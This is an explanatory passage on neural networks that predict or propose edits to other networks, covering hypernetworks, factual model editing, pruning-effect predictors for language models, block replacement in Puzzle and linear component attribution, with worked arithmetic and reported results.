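# Neural networks that predict or propose edits to other neural networks

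## What is a meta-model for editing networks, and what does it have to predict?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. After training, the people who run the network often want to shrink it, correct an outdated fact or add a skill without retraining it from scratch. A meta-model is a model that takes in, predicts or changes another network. Two kinds are relevant to editing. An effect predictor forecasts what a proposed change would do, while an editor takes a goal and produces a change to achieve it.

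Researchers have not settled on names. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar ideas under unrelated labels, and *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) treats "meta-model" and "hypernetwork" as synonyms. It helps to distinguish the two terms. A hypernetwork outputs weights, or weight changes, for another network, so a model that reads a network's weights and predicts its test score is a meta-model but not a hypernetwork.

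### The network under the knife

A network applies its weights in stages, called layers. A simple layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and passes each number in the product through a fixed nonlinear function. Each number that the function returns is the output of one neuron, or unit.

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of blocks. A block typically holds an attention layer, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. The attention layer consists of several attention heads in parallel, and each head has its own weights and draws on tokens in its own pattern. After the last block, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into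 probabilities for the next token.

Perplexity measures how badly those probabilities fit real text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

A loss is a number that measures a network's error. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on new examples.

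The target model is the network to be changed. An edit is any change to its weights or structure made without ordinary retraining. A structural edit removes, replaces or reconnects parts such as layers or attention heads. The effect of an edit is the resulting change in the target model's behavior.

### An effect depends on the input

Take a target small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 2·relu(x) + relu(x − 1)

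Here relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units. At x = 3, the output is 6 + 2 = 8, and deleting the second unit lowers it to 6. At x = 0.5, the output is 1 with or without the second unit, because that unit outputs 0 there.

Measuring the effect of deleting the second unit as a single number requires choosing a set of inputs. The deletion changes the output by −relu(x − 1), which is zero up to x = 1 and decreases from there. Averaged evenly over inputs from 0 to 1, the change is zero, and over inputs from 0 to 3 it is −2/3.

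Large models behave the same way, with bigger consequences. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion weights. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 62.1 to 62.0, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written-out solutions, fell from 48.4 to 36.2. Removing eight MLP layers instead reduced the scores to 59.1 on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. A predictor trained only on MMLU scores would predict little damage from either edit.

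This is partly because a multiple-choice question needs only one comparison among a few options, whereas a model writing out a solution feeds every generated token back in as input. He and colleagues found that softmax magnifies small disturbances, which then persist from step to step. But this can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, and checked only the first token of its answer to simple sums. Accuracy still dropped when the missing layer was near the middle, even though the test involved no long generation. Performance on summarisation, which does need long generation, mostly held up after a layer was removed.

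The effect of an edit can even change sign from one task to another. In *TELL-TALE* (2025), removing early layers pushed accuracy on commonsense questions to near zero, yet removing layer 3 of a Llama model improved its score on a hard version of GSM8K. An effect predictor therefore has to predict the change for a given input, or at least for a given task, because a layer has no single importance that holds across tasks.

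### Forecasting an edit and proposing one

The two tasks run in opposite directions:

- An effect predictor maps (target, edit, input or task) to a change in behaviour.
- An editor maps (target, goal) to an edit.

For the toy network, an effect predictor receives "delete the second unit" and should return −relu(x − 1). An editor might receive the goal "output 7 at x = 3 and change nothing below x = 1". A correct reply is to halve the second unit's outgoing weight, which makes the output 6 + 1 = 7 at x = 3 and leaves outputs below x = 1 unchanged.

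We can use a good enough predictor as an editor by proposing many edits, predicting the effect of each, and keeping the best. If the predictor is differentiable, its gradient can replace this search by showing which way to move the target network's weights. *Imprint Reader* (2026) tries the gradient approach with a model trained to describe weight changes in words. The model's free-form descriptions are unreliable, but the gradient of its score for a chosen description still provides a signal for intervening on the original network.

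Going from editor to predictor is harder, since most editors never output a forecast at all. The training procedure shows why. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, built an editor called MEND for correcting single answers of a language model. Each training step draws a question with its new answer, a rephrasing of that question, and an unrelated question. MEND turns the question and new answer into a weight change. The training program applies the change to the target, runs the edited target on the rephrasing and the unrelated question, and computes

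L = c·L_edit + L_loc

L_edit is the negative log-probability that the edited target gives the new answer to the rephrasing. L_loc is the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the target's predictions on the unrelated question before and after the edit. The constant c sets the trade-off between the two. The program then passes the error back through the edited target into the editor and adjusts the editor's weights, leaving the target's original weights unchanged.

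In this loop, MEND never outputs a prediction of what its edit will do. It must have learned something about how weight changes affect behaviour, or its edits would fail, but that knowledge is implicit in its weights. Users therefore have to apply an edit and test the result to find out whether it works.

The loss compares outputs instead of simply keeping the weight change small, because a tiny change in the weights can alter the output on many inputs, as De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) point out in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They therefore train their editor, KnowledgeEditor, with a limit on how far the edited model's predictions may drift on other inputs, but no limit on the size of the weight change.

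Both directions predate language-model editing. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that one network could produce weight changes for another, under the name "fast weights". Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, applied the idea to modern architectures and coined the term "hypernetwork". In one experiment on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated 12,544 weights of an image classifier, which reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers of 4,970 weights each and predicted their test accuracy from the weights alone. Their best predictors explained more than 98% of the variance in accuracy, and simple statistics of each layer's weights were enough to achieve this. Forecasting an edit is a different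 and probably harder problem, because it requires telling apart two nearly identical networks rather than estimating a property of one finished network.

### Why not just run the edited model?

The obvious objection to effect predictors is a good one, because running the edited model on test data measures the effect directly, without a meta-model. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that, for their own task, measuring accuracy on held-out examples would probably be a very strong baseline. They read the weights mainly to understand training better.

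A learned predictor is useful because there are too many possible edits to test them all. Suppose a model has 32 layers and somebody wants to remove eight. A mask is a list of ones and zeros marking which layers stay. There are 10,518,300 masks with exactly eight zeros, and testing them all at one minute each would take about 20 years. If any number of layers can be removed, there are more than four billion masks. Weight edits can't be enumerated at all, because weights vary continuously. Even a moderately accurate predictor can rule out most of the candidates and leave a short list for real tests.

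The alternative to a learned editor is to optimise the weight change directly. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists the usual ways of computing an edit as fine-tuning, learned hypernetworks, and closed-form updates, which solve for the weight change with a formula. Optimisation starts afresh for every new edit, whereas a learned editor does most of the computation once, in training, and then produces each new edit quickly. This is called amortisation, after the accounting term for spreading out a cost.

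Let J(e; g) measure how badly edit e serves goal g. Ordinary optimisation searches for the e that minimises J for one g. Amortised optimisation trains a model to map any g directly to a good e. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from image modelling in which a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. These rounded times give a speed-up of about 20,000 times, though Amos reports 25,000.

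There are two ways to train such a model. The regression approach trains it to copy known solutions to a set of problems. The objective-based approach scores the model's own proposals with J and minimises the average score. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) notes that the objective-based approach needs no solved examples. This matters for editing networks because nobody has a library of correct weight edits to copy. MEND's training loop is objective-based.

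Amortisation saves time only if the editor is used for enough edits to make up for its training. Mitchell and colleagues report that MEND trains in under a day on a single GPU, even for targets with more than ten billion weights. As an illustration with made-up timings, suppose training takes a full day, direct optimisation takes a minute per edit, and the editor takes a second per edit. The editor would then make up for its training time after roughly 1,460 edits.

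An amortised model learns only from the range of goals in its training data, so it may quickly return a bad answer to a request outside that range. Amos observes that models that predict a whole solution at once work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a single 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix in a large language model can have 100 million entries. MEND and KnowledgeEditor get around this by learning to transform the gradient for the requested correction, which is a much smaller task than predicting 100 million numbers from scratch.

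### Two lists of weights, one function

A meta-model that reads weights directly meets another difficulty. Write the toy network as a list of units, each with its incoming weight, its offset and its outgoing weight:

- unit A: 1, 0, 2
- unit B: 1, −1, 1

Listing B before A changes the order of the numbers, but the network still adds the same two terms and computes the same f(x). Reordering hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen with observing this in 1990. For a two-layer network W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinear function, permuting the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way changes both matrices but not the output.

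Sixteen units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and a meta-model that treats each ordering as a new network wastes most of its training data. An effect predictor should give the same forecast for every ordering, a property called invariance. An editor should be equivariant, meaning that if two units swap places, its changes to them swap too.

Ignoring this symmetry can make a meta-model much less accurate. Atkinson trained 60,000 variants of an image classifier, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and used a meta-model to predict the kind from the weights. The right answer was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time. Adding copies of the classifiers with their neurons reordered to the training data raised that to 86.2%. Navon and colleagues instead build the symmetry into the meta-model's architecture. This matters most for metanetworks, which take all of a target's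 weights as input. An editor trained for one fixed target can mostly ignore the symmetry, because that target's neurons stay in the same order.

### What counts as a good edit

Three measures have become standard for edits that correct an answer. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues (2021), a language model names Theresa May as the British prime minister, and an edit is meant to change the answer to Boris Johnson.

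- Reliability: the edited model gives the new answer to the question in the edit, "Who is the prime minister of the UK?"
- Generality: it also gives the new answer to rephrasings, such as "Who is the UK PM?"
- Locality: it leaves unrelated answers alone, such as the one about which team Messi plays for.

All three are needed, because a method can easily score well on one or two while failing another. An edit that changes nothing, for example, would have perfect locality. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on a set of invented facts, using GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Plain fine-tuning of selected layers scored 99.9% on reliability and 97.5% on generality, but only 1.0% on locality, because it also changed the model's answers to nearly everything else. KnowledgeEditor had the opposite problem, with 94.4% locality but 13.4% reliability.

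Papers use these labels differently. Yao and colleagues write "generalization" for generality and note that others call locality "specificity". De Cao and colleagues use "generality" to mean the ability to edit a model that wasn't specially prepared for editing, and their "reliability" includes leaving other facts unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues measure locality by the KL divergence on unrelated inputs, while Yao and colleagues count how often the prediction stays the same, so their locality figures can't be compared directly. *LOKI* (2026) still scores its edits on reliability, generalization and locality, but switches to perplexity on the desired text when the task is to correct a hallucinated passage.

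## Can the effect of removing or replacing parts of a language model be predicted without running it?

There are roughly ten million ways to remove eight layers from a 32-layer language model. Testing all of them at one minute each would take about 20 years, but testing 775 would take about 13 hours. If the results follow a pattern, a small model can learn it from those 775 tests and estimate the rest almost instantly.

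How much time a predictor saves depends on how long a real test takes. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) removed attention heads from Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and each test took about 13 minutes because it measured social bias as well as perplexity. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 8,000 versions of the same model in 15 minutes by measuring perplexity on just ten short passages. At that speed, one GPU could test all ten million options in two weeks, so that search wouldn't need a predictor. But the model has 1,024 attention heads, which allow 2^1024 combinations, far too many to test at any speed.

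### Fitting a predictor to measured examples

Removing parts of a network is called pruning. The systems that forecast its effects mostly follow the same procedure:

1. Draw random samples of what to remove. A sample is either a mask or a list of pruning ratios, which give the share of each layer to remove.
2. Prune the target model accordingly, run it on test text and record a score such as perplexity.
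3. Train a small model to predict the score from the mask or the ratios, and hold back some samples to check it.
4. Score many new candidates with the predictor, drawing them at random or letting a search algorithm propose them.
5. Run the target model with the best-looking candidates and keep the one that really does best.

The predictor learns how one model's average score on one test set depends on the mask, without receiving any text or the target's weights, which a metanetwork would receive. It can therefore predict perplexity accurately and still miss a collapse in written-out maths like the one He and colleagues measured.

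*Pruning Large Language Models via Accuracy Predictor* (Ji, Cao and Liu, 2023) is an early example for large language models. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it, to predict a pruned Llama-2-7B's perplexity on two collections of text and its accuracy on the MMLU exam. The inputs are 54 pruning ratios, one for the attention layer and one for the MLP layer in each of 27 of the model's 32 blocks.

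Ma, Cui and Qin (2025), in *Beyond Manually Designed Pruning Policies with Second-Level Performance Prediction*, represent the mask as a 32-by-32 image, with a row for each block of the model and a column for each group of attention channels. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, takes this image as input and predicts the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the pruned model's output probabilities differ from the original's. They use these predictions to train a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards. Given an overall pruning ratio, the agent chooses one of three existing formulas for layer importance and a scaling factor that controls how unevenly to spread the pruning across layers.

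Dasu and colleagues use two small networks, one for bias and one for perplexity. Both take a string of ones and zeros that marks which attention heads to remove. To measure bias, they prompt the language model with sentences about different social groups, score how toxic the replies are, and add up how far each group's average lies from the overall average. The search method is simulated annealing. It switches one head on or off at a time, accepts every change that lowers the predicted cost, and accepts a harmful change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase in cost. The "temperature" T falls during the search, so harmful changes become rarer. The cost is

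ε · (predicted bias) + (1 − ε) · (predicted perplexity)

where ε sets how much reducing bias matters. A prediction takes 0.34 milliseconds, which lets the search examine about 2,900 masks per second.

Ding and colleagues don't search over masks. Their predictor, a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units, forecasts the original perplexity divided by the pruned model's perplexity, so a score of 1 means no damage. They then use it to estimate each layer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player contributes to a team. For layer i, this is the average of

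f(mask with layer i) − f(mask without layer i)

over many masks, where f is the predicted score. The layers with the lowest averages go first. Estimating these averages on 80,000 masks took 15 minutes. Ding and colleagues put the time for doing the same with real tests at about 320 hours, although their own testing speed implies about 80.

| System | Measured samples | Predicted quantity | Error on held-out samples |
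|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 525 | Perplexity and MMLU accuracy | R² of 0.80 |
| Ma and colleagues | 775 | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Average error below 0.0011 |
| Dasu and colleagues, on Llama-2-7B | 27,493 | Bias and perplexity, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 | Mean squared error of 0.0046 for bias and 0.010 for perplexity |
| Ding and colleagues, on Llama-2-7B | 8,000 | Original perplexity divided by pruned perplexity | R² of about 0.94 |

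R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average score.

Raw perplexity is hard to predict because it has no upper limit. In Dasu and colleagues' data, one pruned version of GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, had a perplexity above one trillion. Dividing every value by that maximum would have made perplexities of 37 and 45 practically identical, so they cap extreme values before scaling. Ding and colleagues' ratio solves the same problem by giving all severely damaged models values near zero.

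### A low error can still be too large

A mean squared error of 0.0046, as in the table, means the predicted bias is typically off by about 0.07. In the final tests on Llama-2-7B, Dasu and colleagues reduced bias from 0.400 to 0.316, while the best rival method reached 0.342. The predictor's typical error is more than twice the gap between the two methods. Some of that error is probably measurement noise, because each training example used only a fraction of the bias prompts. Even so, a predictor this rough can separate good regions from bad ones but can't reliably rank the leading candidates.

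The very low error that Ma and colleagues report is little evidence of accuracy on masks outside the family they sampled. They generated their samples from 25 pruning ratios, three importance formulas and 11 scaling factors, including zero. At a scaling factor of zero, all three formulas give the same uniform pruning, so the grid contains 25 × (3 × 10 + 1) = 775 distinct settings, which matches the number of samples. The samples therefore appear to be the complete grid, with a fifth held back for testing, and most of the test masks would have close neighbours in the training data. The test is still suitable for the agent, which searches the same family of masks.

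Ding and colleagues tested their predictor outside its training range. They trained it on masks that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. When they replaced one of the five groups in the test set with masks that keep only 16 layers, R² fell to 0.92. Replacing a second group with masks that keep 14 lowered it to 0.87. When they also replaced a third group with masks that keep 12, R² fell to 0.25, even though two of the five groups still matched the training data.

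The choice of training masks also affects the final model. If you flip a coin for each of 32 layers, you keep 16 on average, which is far heavier pruning than most users want. When Ding and colleagues generated training masks fully at random, their model with nine layers removed had a perplexity of 60.0 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. When they used equal numbers of masks at each of the five chosen depths, the perplexity was 24.6.

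Decision trees are poor at predicting the effect of pruning ratios outside their training range. Ji and colleagues trained theirs on pruning ratios of 10% to 50%, then let the search go up to 70% in layers that seemed unimportant. A standard decision tree splits its inputs at thresholds between values seen in training, so it makes the same prediction for 70% as for 50%, and its prediction doesn't include any harm from the extra pruning.

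### Do the predictors lead to better models?

The clearest gains are over uniform pruning, which removes the same share of every layer. Ji and colleagues used their predictor to score 10,000 random candidates, then measured 18 of the best. At about the same overall pruning ratio, the best of these had 9.5% lower perplexity on WikiText-2 than a uniformly pruned model. They also report a 6.3% gain on MMLU, but the pruned models they list scored between 0% and 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so differences between those scores don't measure knowledge.

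The method from Ma and colleagues has a smaller advantage over stronger rivals. When pruning 20% to 40% of Llama-2-7B, they report 33.4% lower perplexity than uniform pruning, but only 2.6% lower than AlphaPruning, a hand-designed rule for deciding how much to remove from each layer. Their largest headline figure is an 85% reduction after removing half of Llama-3-8B, from 984 with another method, BlockPruner, to 150 with theirs. The intact model's perplexity is 6.2, so both pruned models are badly damaged. The result at 20% pruning is more useful, with average accuracy on seven tasks of 57.5%, compared with 52.9% for the best rival and 64.5% for the intact model.

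The predictor cuts the time for one evaluation from 98 seconds to 1.5 seconds, but it first requires measuring 775 samples, which takes about 21 hours at 98 seconds each. Training an agent takes 150 rounds with five pruning ratios each, or 750 evaluations, so training one agent with real tests would take about as long as measuring the samples. The predictor saves time when the user trains further agents on the same target model.

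Dasu and colleagues compared their method with FASP, the strongest competing method in their experiments, which removes each head alone, measures the change in bias and perplexity, and ranks the heads accordingly. Their method achieved lower bias and lower perplexity than FASP on four of six models. On GPT-J, it reduced bias from 0.446 to 0.264, compared with 0.288 for FASP, at nearly the same perplexity. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced bias more than FASP did but raised perplexity from 6.78 to 7.22, while FASP left perplexity unchanged. The masks chosen to reduce gender bias also reduced measured bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models.

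Collecting the data and training the predictors for Llama-2-7B took about 1,900 GPU hours, enough for nearly 8,800 full tests at 13 minutes each. Dasu and colleagues don't report how well simulated annealing would do with that many full tests and no predictor. They include random pruning but don't say how many random masks they tried.

SLEB, a greedy search, is a good comparison for Ding and colleagues' method. It removes the least important layer, scores the remaining layers again, and repeats. Removing nine of 32 layers this way takes 252 tests if each round tests every remaining layer, while Ding and colleagues use 8,000. On Llama-2-7B, their method gave a lower perplexity after nine removals (24.6 against 27.5), but SLEB was slightly better after three (14.2 against 14.7).

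After 12 removals, Ding and colleagues report a much larger lead over SLEB, 38.1 against 58.1, but that lead depends on the settings. When they varied only the number of measured masks, between 3,000 and 15,000, the result ranged from 38.1 to 54.6 with no steady trend. Using 100 calibration passages instead of ten gave 61.9, worse than SLEB. The results for nine removals stayed between 24.6 and 25.8 under the same variations, so the smaller lead is more believable. On Llama-3-8B, SLEB was clearly better on WikiText-2 after 12 removals, at 127 against 305, but worse on two other collections of text.

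### The winner looks better than it is

Searching over predictions adds another error because it favors candidates whose perplexity the predictor underestimates. Suppose 10,000 candidates have the same true perplexity, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The search picks the candidate with the lowest predicted perplexity, which is the one with the most negative error. The lowest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −3.85, so the chosen candidate's predicted perplexity is on average 3.85 × 0.5 ≈ 1.9 points below its true perplexity.

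This happens even when the predictor is unbiased. A longer search makes it worse, but slowly. The illusion is about 1.25 points with 100 candidates and about 2.4 with a million.

Candidates differ in true perplexity, so part of the winner's predicted advantage is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true perplexities and σ that of the prediction errors. If both are normal and independent, the candidate with the best prediction out of 10,000 appears 3.85 × √(τ² + σ²) better than the average candidate, and a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that advantage comes from prediction error. If τ and σ are both 0.5, the winner appears 2.7 points better than average but is actually about 1.4 points better.

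By the same arithmetic, a predictor may add little to simply keeping the best sample in its training data. If scores are normally distributed and the measurements exact, the best of 525 training samples should be about 3.1 standard deviations better than average. A well-calibrated predictor with an R² of 0.80, picking from 10,000 new candidates of the same kind, should find one about 3.4 standard deviations better than average. That improvement is real but small for the added complexity. None of the four pruning papers compares its final choice with the best sample in its own training data, though this check would be informative and take little extra compute.

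### When search exploits the predictor

The calculation assumes that errors are the same size for all masks. If they aren't, a search algorithm can do worse than random selection, because it looks for masks with low predictions. If the predictions for some unusual kind of mask are much too low, the search will tend to select masks of that kind.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Dasu and colleagues searched for the lowest predicted bias without considering perplexity. With accurate predictions and a thorough search, this should produce the lowest possible bias. On Llama-2-7B, it produced a measured bias of 0.37, while the search that also kept perplexity low reached 0.317. Repeating the experiment gave the same pattern. Dasu and colleagues suggest that the relation between bias and perplexity in this model is complex. Exploitation of the bias predictor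 would also explain the result, since a search that ignores damage to the model can select masks for which the predictor is unreliable. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the predicted and measured bias of the chosen masks, but the paper doesn't report the predicted values. Searching on bias alone also brought no benefit on GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the differences were small enough to be noise.

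A search can also exploit an incomplete goal, even when the predictor works perfectly. On GPT-Neo-125M, minimising predicted bias alone reduced measured bias to 0.196 but raised perplexity to about 20 million. A model that outputs gibberish can score low on bias because it treats every social group alike. Ma and colleagues' agent could similarly improve its score by pruning less than the user asked for, so they divide the predicted damage by the amount actually pruned.

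The simplest remedy is to re-measure the candidates that the search selects. Ji and colleagues ran real tests on 18 candidates, and Dasu and colleagues measure the true bias and perplexity of the mask that the search returns. Re-measurement corrects the reported score, but it doesn't help if all the finalists are bad. Picking the best of several re-measured candidates also introduces a small selection error, so the final figure should come from data that wasn't used to choose among them.

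Real tests can also be done in stages. *Hyperband*, a method described in *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), trains many candidate networks briefly, drops most of them, and trains the rest for longer. The survey points out that a search can determine whether a candidate beats the current best without measuring its exact accuracy. A pruning search could likewise test a few hundred candidates on a little text and the leading dozen on much more.

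A more thorough remedy is to retrain the predictor during the search on the candidates that the search finds. If the search picks a candidate that the predictor overrated, the next real test reveals the error, and the measured result is added to the training data. *PRE-NAS* (2022) does something like this when searching for new network designs. Its predictor kept improving over the search with only about 100 training samples, and the algorithm gives it more candidates to evaluate only after a round of accurate predictions. Ma and colleagues plan to update their predictor while the agent trains, but haven't done so yet.

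One can also train several predictors from different random starting points and rank each candidate by its average predicted perplexity plus a penalty for disagreement among the predictors. Unfamiliar masks then tend to rank lower, because the predictors are likely to disagree about them. The penalty can't correct for an error that all the predictors share, such as the decision trees' failure to account for ratios above 50%. None of the four pruning systems uses such a penalty, so its value for this task remains untested.

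The systems do limit the search. Dasu and colleagues cap the number of heads the search may remove, in line with their training masks. This helps only partly, because a random mask spreads removals across the model, while a search can concentrate the same number in a few layers.

### Replacing blocks without a learned predictor

Replacing a part with a more efficient version gives far more options than removing it. In *Puzzle* (2024), Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at NVIDIA allow six versions of the attention layer and nine of the MLP layer in each of the 80 blocks of Llama-3.1-70B. The versions include narrower layers, a single matrix multiplication, and no layer. That makes 54 combinations per block and about 10^138 possible models.

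Puzzle predicts the effect of replacing blocks without training a predictor. It first trains each replacement layer to imitate the original layer, using the inputs that layer receives in the original model. It trains attention and MLP replacements separately, so each block needs at most 15 replacement layers rather than one replacement for each of the 54 attention-MLP combinations. Puzzle then puts one replacement block at a time into the original model, runs it, and measures the KL divergence between the new next-token predictions and the original ones. With at most 53 alternatives for each of 80 blocks, this takes at most 4,240 tests. To predict the effect of any combination of blocks, Puzzle adds up their KL divergences.

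Write s(i, j) for the score of option j in block i. The search has to pick one option for every block so as to

minimise Σ s(i, j), subject to limits on Σ memory(i, j) and Σ running time(i, j)

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. A standard solver for mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some choices are all-or-nothing) finds a good answer in seconds. The memory and timing figures come from measurements on the actual hardware. Finally, the assembled model is trained as a whole to imitate the original.

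The result, Nemotron-51B, processes 2.17 times as much text per second as the original on the benchmark hardware, fits on a single H100 GPU, and keeps 98.4% of the original's average benchmark accuracy. The assembled model scored 78.4 on MMLU before its final training on 45 billion tokens and 80.2 afterward, compared with 81.7 for the original.

Puzzle uses no learned predictor, so it doesn't need to sample whole combinations. The number of tests grows with the number of blocks times the options for each, and every score is measured directly. The search therefore can't exploit errors in a fitted function, although noise still favours options that scored well by chance. Summing the scores also suits the solver, which can enforce exact hardware limits. For a different GPU, the user remeasures the running times and reruns the solver, but keeps the same trained blocks and quality scores.

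Adding up the scores of individual changes ignores how the changes interact. Each replacement is trained on signals from the intact model, but in the assembled model it receives the output of other replacements, and their errors can build up. Ding and colleagues give a small example with layer removal. Removing layer 27, 10 or 11 of a language model alone gives a perplexity of 14.98, 14.99 or 15.02, so adding up the scores favours removing 27 and 10. Removing 10 and 11 is slightly better, with a perplexity of 15.43 compared with 15.45 for 27 and 10. The difference could be much larger when dozens of blocks are changed. Nemotron-51B's final scores can't be used to judge how accurate the sums were, because the final training repaired some of the damage before those tests.

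## Can the effect of an edit be found by adding up scores for single components?

Puzzle adds up a score for each block to predict the damage from replacing many of them. The same idea can work with thousands of small parts instead of 80 blocks, and with a separate prediction for every input. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) calls the general task "component modelling".

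A component model estimates a trained network's output on one input, z, after a researcher disables some of the network's N components, usually by setting their weights to zero. A component is any part that the researcher treats as a unit, such as an attention head, a row of a weight matrix, or a convolutional filter (a small grid of weights that slides across an image). If C is the set of disabled components, the output is written f(z, C). The component model takes a mask of the N components and estimates f(z, C) without running the network. The perplexity predictors in the previous section also take a mask, but they forecast an average over a whole test set.

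Shah and colleagues concentrate on the linear case, which they call component attribution:

g(m) = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

Here mᵢ is the mask's entry for component i, and wᵢ is that component's score. Disabling a set of components lowers the prediction by the sum of their scores. The output has to be a single number, so for classifiers it is the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct answer minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. A positive margin means the network gets the input right.

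The components of a neural network interact nonlinearly, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a plain sum of component scores is the wrong form in principle. The sum could still be accurate enough to be useful, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Fitting the scores

Their estimator, COAR (component attribution via regression), disables a small random share of the components, runs the network on z, records the margin, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Linear regression then finds the b and w that minimise the squared differences between g(m) and the recorded margins. Shah and colleagues test the scores by drawing new random masks and computing, for each input, the correlation between predicted and true margins.

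| Network and task | Components | Share disabled | Runs per input | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10) | about 2,300 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs (ImageNet) | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, next token in short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions about a passage | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

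The first two networks are image classifiers and the last two are language models. A correlation of 0.65 means the sum accounts for about 42% of the variation in the margin, and 0.85 means about 72%. GPT-2's correlation may be higher partly because its output measure is the average margin over every token in a story, which is probably smoother than the margin on one answer.

The strongest of four baselines, leave-one-out, disables each component alone and uses the change in output as that component's score. Its correlation on ResNet-50 was only 0.34. Leave-one-out and COAR both add up one score per component, but leave-one-out measures a component's effect in an otherwise intact network, whereas COAR averages the effect over networks that are also missing about 1,100 other components, as in the test. Puzzle's block scores are a type of leave-one-out score.

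COAR's scores were also less accurate when more of the network was disabled. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when Shah and colleagues disabled 15% of the components instead of the 10% used for fitting.

Fitting the scores for one image takes 100,000 runs, while directly measuring the effect of removing one set of components takes a single run. Using a fifth of the runs on ResNet-18 lowered the correlation by only about 0.05, but fitting the scores still saves computation only for someone who wants to compare a great many edits.

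### Turning scores into edits

A linear predictor is easy to use as an editor, because finding the best edit requires only sorting the scores, with no search over masks. Shah and colleagues choose some target inputs, whose predictions they want to change, and some reference inputs, whose predictions should stay the same. For each component they compute

τ = (average score on targets − average score on references) / standard error of the difference

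They disable the components with the most negative τ to raise the margin on the targets, or those with the most positive τ to lower it. They tested this on five tasks, all with image classifiers.

| Goal | Components disabled | Effect on targets | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one misclassified photograph | 3 in the example shown | "Keyboard" becomes "ballpoint pen" | Median accuracy loss of at most 0.2% over all such corrections |
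| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | Accuracy on the class falls from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group, bird photographs | 210 | Accuracy rises from 64% to 83% | No loss in average accuracy |
| Help the worst-served group, celebrity photographs | 26 | Accuracy rises from 47% to 85% | 5% drop in test accuracy |
| Remove a planted trigger that makes images read as "airplane" | 25 | Accuracy on images with the trigger rises from 37% to 84% | At most 1% change on other images |
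| Resist misleading text stuck on objects | 300 | Accuracy rises from 51% to 89% | Accuracy on clean images preserved |

The two group edits count as one task. The components for the last edit were chosen using artificial text, but the edit also raised accuracy on photographs with real misleading text from 54% to 86%.

These figures come from running the edited networks, so they don't depend on how accurate the predictions were. They also show that a predictor with a correlation of 0.65 can find a useful edit. But the averages don't show some side effects. After the ballpoint pen correction, the images whose margins moved most, in either direction, were of similar-looking objects. Shah and colleagues don't claim that disabling parts is the best way to edit a network, and they didn't try these edits on GPT-2 or Phi-2.

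### When two heads do the same job

Suppose two attention heads do the same job, so that removing either one leaves the loss unchanged but removing both raises it by 2. Leave-one-out gives each head a score of 0, so adding the scores predicts that removing both is harmless.

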